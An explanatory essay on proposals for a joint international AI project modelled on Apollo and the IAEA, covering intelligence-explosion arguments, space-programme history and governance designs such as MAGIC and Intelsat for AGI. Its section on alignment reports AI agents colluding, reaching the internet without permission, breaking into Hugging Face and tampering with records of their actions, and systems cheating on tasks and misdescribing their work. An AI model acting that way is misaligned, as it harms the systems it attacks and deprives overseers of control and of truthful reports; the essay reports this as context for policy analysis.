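# A joint international project to develop advanced AI safely, modelled on the Apollo Program and the IAEA

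## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Under a proposed joint international project on advanced AI, several states would fund, staff and govern a single programme to build very capable AI safely, and an international body would check that nobody built such AI outside it. Supporters model the programme on the Apollo Program, which landed American astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. They model the international body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As of December 2026, neither the programme nor the body exists, and competing companies, chiefly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems.

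### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI must at least match the most competent people, and note that a few writers think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. In 2026 the US government began using "super intelligence" for AI in general, a much broader meaning than the one the proposal depends on.

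Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misdescribe their own work. In one case it cites, OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. Some found a way to message each other, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Supporters of a joint project fear that a system too capable for anyone to stop could fail in the same way.

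Training an AI model takes compute, or computing work. Developers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and run it on large numbers of specialised AI chips. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and such models are called open-weight. Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies or people. They may steal weights, buy chips or work out the method themselves.

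Compute matters to the proposal because inspectors can count it. A treaty could set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a licence, an inspection or a ban applied. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, keeps rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on one narrow measure of how well it predicts text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. A fixed threshold would loosen at something like that rate unless somebody kept lowering it.

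### The argument in steps

The case for the proposal runs as follows.

1. Developers who compete cut safety work. While one of them tests a system or holds it back, a rival can release first, so each does less than it would do if it were alone.
2. A single project without rivals could slow down or stop at the points where its systems became dangerous, and spend the time on alignment.
3. It could afford to do so only while nobody outside was able to overtake it. Otherwise the race would start again, this time with governments as the runners.
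4. The project therefore needs exclusivity, a rule that only it may develop AI above an agreed limit, and exclusivity needs an inspectorate to find those who break the rule.

Rendall and colleagues document the pressure to race for advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a change in U.S. policy might relieve much of the pressure without a joint project, and sooner than one could.

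A single project would not necessarily slow down, because it would lose one motive for haste but keep several others. Governments that had paid for it would want medicines, growth and perhaps weapons, and its scientists would want results. Chan and colleagues also point out that the checks states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest. A successful joint project would be such an actor, so it matters a great deal who owns it.

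The lead the project would need and the time an inspectorate would have to catch a violator both depend on how fast AI can improve, including whether an intelligence explosion could occur.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote the passage to dispute the word "unquestionably". Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion less dramatically, as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less.

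The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, which amounts to hiring more and faster researchers, and this produces better AI systems that take over more of the research. Software improvements make the loop fast because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

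Several things could stall the loop. Ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a sum. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. By what percentage does the rate of further improvement change? Their answer has the form a + b × c:

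- a is the direct effect of old ideas on the discovery of new ones, which in industries from farming to semiconductors is well below one;
- c is the gain in AI capability from the better algorithms;
- b is how much faster the more capable AI finds the next improvement.

If the total exceeds one, progress accelerates with no extra people or chips. If it falls short, the growth rate declines.

For a world in which AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues use a related quantity that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated from past progress in three subfields of AI. Values above one again mean acceleration, and the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If these estimates held and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, but it is far from certain that both conditions would be met. The limited data available also suggest that software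 alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, and it is unclear whether they do.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the explosion has not begun but is getting closer. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, however, that a one-point gain on a standard index of model capability would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% and rising. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold. The AI Futures Project appears to expect the explosion in 2027, judging by the title of a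 November update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

The speed of AI progress is critical for a joint project. At ten times today's pace, a five-week lead would give a covert developer the equivalent of about a year's lead now. The project would be most vulnerable when it paused for safety work, as its founders would want it to, and an inspectorate that took months to settle a dispute would be of little use. If AI keeps improving at its recent, steadier rate, inspectors would have time to find a cheat and governments would have time to respond, but the case for a complete monopoly would also be weaker.

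### OpenAI's two suggestions

Both parts of the proposal appear in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May 2023. They wrote that the leading developers would need some coordination and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI capability.

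They also expected the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Any effort above a threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, and companies could start following the rules voluntarily before any country made them law. They wanted no licences or audits of this kind for efforts below the threshold.

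OpenAI did not endorse the full proposal. Its post offered the government project as one of two options and did not demand that everyone outside it stop. OpenAI argued against halting superintelligence altogether because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders grows, so a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. A rule that allowed one project and forbade the rest would need much the same surveillance, since inspectors would still have to find every other attempt.

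Altman returned to the idea of an inspectorate on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said the world may need "something like the IAEA" that can respond rapidly to changing circumstances (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, 2026). In the same speech, he said early versions of true superintelligence were perhaps a couple of years away (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". A project of many states would still be a monopoly, though not one held by a single company or country. The US government opposes formal global structures for AI governance, as Brookings (2026) observed after the summit.

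By October Altman was presenting the two parts to his staff as alternatives. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* lists the three outcomes: an IAEA-like body that audits systems before release, a consortium in which the leading companies pool their research, and a single company that outgrows its rivals and deprives them of chips. He reportedly favoured the IAEA-like body and called dominance by one company terrible. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, and supporters of a joint project want to remove that pressure.

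### What the labels imply

People who argue about these ideas often do so by analogy, and each analogy brings assumptions about secrecy, ownership and purpose.

| Label | The original | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US wartime programme that built the atomic bomb | A secret, military, national effort |
| Apollo Program | US programme that landed people on the Moon | A public, civilian, national effort |
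| CERN | European particle physics laboratory with many member states | Open science that states share |
| IAEA | International agency that inspects nuclear material | Inspection, with no development of its own |

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program were similar in scale. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put each at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They prefer Apollo as a model because secret, military development would feed public suspicion and could provoke a militarised race with China, but they still propose an American programme for American leadership. The joint project keeps Apollo's scale and civilian character but drops its national purpose, which is a major change because Apollo grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies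 now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes combined, so a joint project with an Apollo-sized budget would start out smaller than the AI industry.

"CERN for AI" is the vaguest of the four. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose and grouped the versions into five concepts. The IAEA label is clearer but covers only the inspectorate, and the agency's record is mixed. Quartz noted in its article on OpenAI's post that North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the agency. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) goes further, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

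### The main positions

Supporters of one exclusive project want all development above an agreed limit to take place inside it, with an inspectorate to keep everyone else below that limit. Others want a joint project for safety research only. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches one, the AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models while companies might continue their own work. Some want a group of allied states to build frontier AI together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives a motive for this, describing how the US government used export controls to shut down a leading American model, Fable 5, with little regard for its allies. Others, including Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, want a ban and no project.

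AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* fits none of these. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The group fears the race as much as supporters of a joint project do, but its plan assumes that many developers can hold back under an agreement. If they can, slowing down does not require a single developer.

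## The Apollo Program and later joint space projects

### How NASA ran Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. The Soviet Union had just sent the first person into space, and a US-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy wanted a dramatic response. NASA, the civilian space agency, could offer him one because it already had plans for a Moon flight, as Lambright explains in *Managing America to the Moon*.

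NASA supervised Apollo but contracted out between 90% and 95% of the work to companies and universities. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the Moon rocket. North American also built the spacecraft, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied the guidance system. More than 250 subcontractors made parts for the Saturn rockets alone, according to *The Program Management Concept*. To coordinate this work, NASA put design, purchasing, testing and operations under one central authority. James Webb, who led the agency from 1961 to 1968, always said that managing Apollo was harder than developing its technology, Brink News reports.

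Webb could also get a decision from Kennedy when he needed one. NASA's engineers disagreed about whether to send one enormous rocket straight to the Moon, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or send a small lander down from a mother ship circling the Moon. They chose the lander because it saved the most weight. Kennedy's science adviser thought it too risky, but Kennedy sided with Webb. When the head of crewed spaceflight went to the press to demand more money, Kennedy sided with Webb again, and the man soon left.

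The flights built up to a Moon landing in stages. Mercury capsules carried one astronaut. Gemini's two-man crews practised docking and stayed in orbit for up to two weeks. A robot lander, Surveyor, touched down on the Moon in June 1966 and showed that the soil would bear a crewed ship. Apollo 7 tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon that December. Two more flights tested equipment and manoeuvres before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

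The program's worst failure was a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. Investigators thought an exposed wire had probably started it. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the design of the hatch made escape harder. A contractor had warned the spacecraft's manager about fire, but he had not acted. In 1965 another manager, Sam Phillips, had sharply criticised North American's work in a report, but his superiors softened the message each time they passed it up, and Webb learned of the report only after the fire.

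President Johnson let NASA investigate itself. After about three months, its team blamed both NASA and North American for careless engineering. Webb replaced several managers, made North American do the same, and hired Boeing to oversee how the rocket and spacecraft fitted together. Engineers redesigned the hatch, changed the cabin's atmosphere and fireproofed the materials. Astronauts flew again after 21 months.

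A government programme with no commercial competitor had cut corners, and Congress and the press asked whether the deadline was to blame. NASA kept taking large risks to meet it. To save time, it tested all the parts of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first launch, although the designers would have preferred to add them one by one. It sent Apollo 8 to the Moon early because the lander was late and intelligence suggested that the Soviets might try the same flight. Both decisions worked. But supporters of a joint AI project want an organisation that can let a deadline slip, unlike Apollo, which NASA built to meet one.

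### What Apollo cost, and what that would buy now

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked in 1966, when NASA as a whole received about 4.4% of the federal budget. NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractors' staff rose from 36,500 to 376,700 in 1965. At its height, the programme employed around 400,000 people.

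Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of Apollo, which was spread over thirteen years.

Adjusting Apollo's cost for inflation understates how much of the country's effort went into it, because the American economy has grown so much since. Casey Dreier, who compiled The Planetary Society's figures, calculated in *A new accounting for Apollo* in 2019 that a programme taking the same share of the economy would cost $641 billion. The figure would be higher today, but the four companies could still pay for such a programme with little more than a year's investment.

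The comparison is rough because much of the companies' money goes into data centres that serve paying customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The spending also depends on investors' patience. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and that Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day after its October results. A slump would bring the companies' budgets closer to what governments might pay.

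A project that spent $100 billion a year, the same share of today's economy as Apollo took in its time, would currently have about a seventh of the four companies' investment budget, so it could not outbuild them. Governments would have to spend far more than the United States spent on Apollo, rent or take over the companies' data centres, or stop the companies from training the most capable models. Exclusivity therefore has a financial purpose as well as a safety one, because an Apollo-sized budget would go much further if nobody outside the project could train a rival model.

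### Why Apollo succeeded

Besides its funding, Apollo had the advantage that anyone with a television could see whether it had succeeded, so voters and politicians did not need to trust NASA's account of its own progress. About a fifth of the world's population reportedly watched the first landing.

The science was also mostly settled. NASA's studies had shown that a landing was feasible, and Lambright judges that Apollo was much more an engineering enterprise than a scientific one. The engineers needed big advances in rockets, computers and heat-resistant materials, and success was not certain. But they knew the relevant laws of motion and could calculate in advance how much fuel and thrust a landing would take.

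When something failed during Apollo, people could study it and try again. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts and nearly ended the programme, but it harmed nobody outside the capsule, and investigators could examine the wreck. When an oxygen tank ruptured on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew used the lander as a lifeboat to get home. Alignment research may well lack these advantages, especially if a failed superintelligence left nobody able to correct the mistake.

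NASA also had a single government funding it. It answered to one president and one Congress, and Webb worked hard to keep the support of both. He placed a new centre for crewed flight near Houston, home of Albert Thomas, the congressman whose subcommittee controlled NASA's budget. The Planetary Society observes that Apollo got the money it needed on time, while most later NASA programmes did not and fell behind schedule. If several governments had funded Apollo, Webb would have had to involve all of them in the dispute over the route to the Moon, and each would have had its own contractors to protect.

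Americans funded Apollo because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. He expects Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the Moon, to have cost about $105 billion by the same point. Artemis can draw on decades of earlier work, which explains some of the gap, but rivalry probably explains much of it, because support for Apollo faded once the race looked won. Spending began to fall three years before the first landing, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

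A joint AI project would need support for longer than that. It would have no end point like the Moon landing, because its member states would have to keep others below the agreed limit for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous. If the main rivals were all members, the rivalry that motivated Apollo's funding would also be gone, and fear of the technology itself would have to replace it.

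### Kennedy's offer to the Soviet Union

Kennedy tried to make Apollo a joint project with the Soviet Union. He twice suggested cooperation to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when they met in Vienna in June 1961. In July 1963 he told reporters that a Moon flight would demonstrate the capacity to dominate space, which he called essential for the United States. Two months later, on 20 September, he publicly proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations and asked why the first flight should be a matter of national competition.

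According to *Rolling the dice on Apollo* in The Space Review, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger was looking for something dramatic to offer Moscow, thought "what the hell", and wrote the idea of a shared Moon flight into a draft of the speech on speculation. Kennedy quickly approved it. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before and had just signed a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and the historian John Logsdon thinks Kennedy meant the flight as the next step.

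Two days before the speech, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote to him that the United States could either use the Soviet effort as a spur to its own or cooperate. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," he wrote in the memo, which is quoted in *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the later Apollo-Soyuz mission. Supporters of a joint AI project want to take that pressure off, but Congress saw its easing as a reason to stop paying for Apollo.

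Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight, asked Kennedy whether he had abandoned the goal. Teague told his staff he would as soon cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas. Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's requested budget from $5.7 billion to $4.2 billion. Rumours that the Soviets had left the race did further damage. In December Congress forbade NASA to spend anything on a joint landing with another country without congressional consent, and repeated the ban in later spending laws.

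NASA's engineers also had doubts. Robert Gilruth, who ran the centre in Houston, said he trembled at the thought of joining American and Soviet equipment, when fitting American spacecraft to American rockets was hard enough. George Mueller, a senior manager, compared future cooperation to Antarctica, where scientists from both countries worked in the same region but "got there in different ships". Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, noted in 1964 that Soviet engineers could learn a great deal from American trade journals, while the Americans barely knew what the Soviet programme could contribute.

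Soviet diplomats in New York seemed delighted with the speech, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called it "very good", as Smith (1963) reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. The Soviet government gave no official reply. Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father had been generally receptive, but the Soviet missile forces were firmly opposed. After Kennedy was assassinated that November, Khrushchev faced a president he did not know, and the Soviets gave the idea no further serious thought, although Johnson's ambassador renewed the offer at the UN in December.

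The account of Khrushchev's interest rests largely on his son's memory, so it is hard to know how close he came to accepting. Opposition in the US Congress is better documented. Congress controlled the money and turned against the idea within weeks, so it could have blocked a joint programme even if Khrushchev had said yes. Kennedy's offer put the national programme at risk without producing a joint one, and a leader who proposed to pool a national AI effort could face the same result.

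When Kennedy spoke, the Soviet government had not yet approved a crewed Moon landing of its own. It did so only in August 1964, after the Soviet chief designer, Sergei Korolev, lobbied for it. One of his engineers thought an American test launch that May had prompted him. The United States had therefore been racing for three years before the Soviet Union formally committed to a landing, and American progress may have contributed to that decision. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence, American progress in AI could draw it into a race in the same way.

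### Apollo-Soyuz and the International Space Station

On 17 July 1975, twelve years after Kennedy's speech, an American Apollo craft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit under an agreement made in May 1972. The nine-day mission successfully tested a docking system that both countries could use. *The Partnership* describes the flight as a first step and an experiment, but American and Russian craft did not dock again until 1995.

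Even this limited task took patience. An American who led one of the working groups complained in his notes that nobody could trust the translations and that the teams spent hours on each other's jargon. In 1974 *Aviation Week* published articles, based on talks with NASA astronauts, that called Soyuz a marginal design and set off a dispute over its safety. The partners could manage these problems because each had built its own ship and they needed to agree only on how to join the two.

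The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states run the International Space Station together, and people have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. Under the partners' 1998 agreement, each owns the modules it supplies and has legal authority over them and over its own citizens on board. NASA coordinates the station as a whole. The partners mostly contribute equipment and launches rather than money, and receive laboratory space and crew time in return. They agree not to sue one another for damage, and an invention legally counts as made in the country whose module the inventor was working in.

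The United States and Russia also depend on each other to run the International Space Station. Russian engines and cargo ships have provided much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American side generates most of its power. Neither country could easily operate the station alone, which helps explain why they kept running it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The International Space Station is an encouraging precedent for a joint AI project in one way, because it shows that states can share a complex machine for decades and keep it working through a serious quarrel. But Russia joined in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the space race was over. The station's division of property would also be hard to apply to AI. A state that lent chips to the project could take them back, but a trained model cannot be divided into national modules, and any partner with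 a copy of the weights would have the whole model.

### The limits on NASA's work with China

China is not a partner in the station. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorises it. The rule covers grants and subcontractors as well as NASA's own staff, and it applies even when no money changes hands, according to the NASA notice reproduced in UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)*. It is called the Wolf Amendment after its author, Representative Frank Wolf. Physics Today's *US spending bill prohibits some US-China collaborations* (2011) reports that Wolf said the United States had nothing to gain from dealing with China and that he did not want to give it a chance to take advantage of American technology. The amendment also covered the White House Office of Science and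 Technology Policy, which advises the president.

The clause applies to bilateral work, so a project with many member states might not be covered. NASA can also seek a waiver if it gives certain assurances to Congress and the FBI. Congress must renew the clause in each year's spending law and could let it lapse.

The trend in 2026 was in the opposite direction. In January the House of Representatives passed a funding bill that kept the restriction. In February two senior Republicans questioned a NASA award because a paper it had supported listed only Stanford and Chinese co-authors, IANS reported in *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*. By June NASA had reportedly warned some researchers that papers written with colleagues in China might violate the restriction, according to *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia,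 2026). The White House budget office then proposed a rule that would effectively extend the restriction to all federally funded research from December. About 88% of 50,000 public comments were negative, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

A rule on that scale would probably affect American scientists who wanted to do alignment research with Chinese colleagues, well before anyone tried to set up a joint project. The US government would have to reverse its policy to bring China into such a project.

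China was kept out of the International Space Station but built its own station, Tiangong. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) overstates the effect of the Wolf Amendment by attributing Tiangong to it, because China had planned a station since the 1990s and launched its first test module only five months after the law passed. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, and if no commercial successor is ready, Tiangong could be the only station with a permanent crew. A state left out of an AI project, such as China, could likewise end the project's monopoly if it caught up, and an inspectorate that the state had never joined would have no right to inspect its data centres.

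### Apollo or Manhattan as a model for AGI

Chessen and Martell argue for an American Apollo partly because they expect AGI to resemble a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, rather than a "wonder weapon" whose owner wins at once. A country would then gain most by using AI throughout its economy, and a secret military programme would be bad at that. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build power plants and data centres, since China builds them faster.

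Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses, develop civilian uses such as health care, pay for research that companies neglect, invest in safety and security, build up national stores of data, expand energy supply, and pursue diplomacy with China.

Apollo had one goal and a deadline, so a voter in 1969 could tell whether NASA had succeeded. It would be much harder to say when a programme for AI education, energy and health care had succeeded, and its seven parts would compete for the same budget. The plan looks more like a broad industrial policy than a Moon landing. It might be a good policy, but Apollo's record provides little evidence about whether it would work.

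Supporters of the project also make Apollo sound less competitive than it was. They hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavour will lower the risk of conflict with China. Kennedy presented Apollo in much the same way while also talking of dominating space, and the Soviet Union still joined the race. Even so, a race to the Moon was safer for both sides than another arms race would have been. An AGI project would be harder to keep peaceful, because the same model could design drugs or attack a power grid.

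Openness was also less risky for NASA than it would be for an AI project. A Soviet engineer who read about an American rocket engine in a trade journal still needed factories and years of testing to build one, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Chessen and Martell recognise this danger and want strong protection against theft. Their programme would therefore disclose its purpose and spending but keep its most capable models secret, which makes it more like the Manhattan Project than the comparison with Apollo implies.

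Supporters of a joint project can adopt the civilian control and public budget, but not easily the rest of the argument. Chessen and Martell think knowledge of AI has already spread too widely to contain, and that trying to restrict access to AGI would probably fail and would slow American progress. If they are right, exclusive control is unattainable, and a joint project with Apollo's budget would have to compete with companies that invest seven times as much.

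## Who would own and govern a joint AI project

Partners in a joint AI project would share one model, whereas the partners in the International Space Station each own the modules they supplied. The AI partners would therefore have to agree on who decides how to train the model, when to release it and when to stop. Most of the detailed proposals base these arrangements on three earlier joint ventures: the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the satellite network Intelsat.

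### How CERN and ITER share cost and control

CERN's roughly 25 member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has no more votes than Slovenia. Large members can accept this because they risk little by losing a vote. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI project on Apollo's scale would spend about $100 billion a year on a technology with obvious military uses, so its largest funder would be unlikely to accept the same vote as its smallest.

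The way CERN grew would be easier to copy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that its members built one particle accelerator after another, each larger and more expensive than the last. They were able to decide each time whether to pay for the next one. Governments could fund AI data centres in the same way.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. They take the most important decisions unanimously. On other matters they look for consensus and, if they can't find it, hold a vote weighted by their contributions. All members get access to the technology.

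When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to switch the reactor on about ten years later. ITER's managers announced in 2024 that research would begin in 2034, followed in 2039 by experiments with the fuel a power station would use. The estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

Much of the delay comes from how the members divided the work. They contribute mostly components rather than cash, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a reactor. Some large parts arrived with edges that did not line up, and the central team had little authority over the national agencies that had ordered them. An outside review in 2013 criticised the management and its slow decisions. Before the agreement, the members spent about 18 months deadlocked over whether to build in France or Japan.

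An AI project could avoid some of these problems by paying cash for chips from the usual suppliers. But governments that paid would probably want data centres and jobs at home, and arguments over sites could take as long as ITER's did. ITER also had no competitor close enough to overtake it when it ran late. An AI project that fell two years behind the leading companies would have little influence over the technology unless governments had already stopped those companies.

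### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better guide than CERN because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid to use the satellites. They voted in proportion to their use of the network, which they estimated at first from telephone traffic. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, a limit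 meant to keep the American share from falling below 50.5%.

The United States still needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes for 14 kinds of important decision, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so they and the United States could then overrule Europe. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

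An American company, COMSAT, managed the network and bought the satellites from other firms through competitive bidding. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched rivals on price and quality, a rule that may have helped Intelsat avoid some of ITER's problems. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, eight months after the agreement, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

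The founders had agreed quickly by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and required COMSAT to hand over management. American officials had expected to lose influence, but they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type, and they got the type they wanted. Forethought recognises that the same bargain might not appeal to a US government that expected its lead in AI to grow.

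### Six designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design. A heavily guarded facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Every country could join, and the United States and China might lead the effort. Members would make cloud-computing companies refuse any training run above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4, released the same year, so the rule would have stopped companies from training another model like it.

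MAGIC's members would share its benefits equitably, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. But only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work, so a member state might not know what MAGIC was building. The paper includes no voting rule or formula for dividing the cost, although governments would probably argue about these most. It also sets aside the question of whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible. Miotti has since argued for a ban without a joint project.

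"Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher William MacAskill, is much more specific. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) even includes a draft treaty. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to producing advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

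The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. All countries that followed the project's rules would share another 10%, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Countries that refused to limit their AI development would lose all AI-related trade.

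The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for a lead long enough to let the project pause. The same note forecasts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid according to their shares, a budget of that size would take about $520 billion from the United States and $150 billion from the other eight together.

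Belfield doubts that the United States would accept any voting system. He considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that each could lead to gridlock or leave the US outvoted. In his "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", the US government would decide after consulting allies and companies, and they could object or leave. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contributed at three levels and received corresponding access to technology and contracts. He also notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

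Belfield's partnership would build its data centres in the United States. It would not ban private training runs, but it would get priority access to the newest AI chips, and perhaps exclusive access for a time. He ranks it above a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but below both on feasibility. The ranks are his judgements, and they would probably change if the United States ignored its partners once the project was running.

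Ho and colleagues describe two bodies that would leave the companies in business. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would study models that companies agreed to share. It would publish its safety findings, and its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions. The project would avoid the hardest arguments about ownership because it would not need to build frontier models. But it would depend on the goodwill of companies, which might fear that visiting researchers could copy a model's weights or work out how to reproduce the model.

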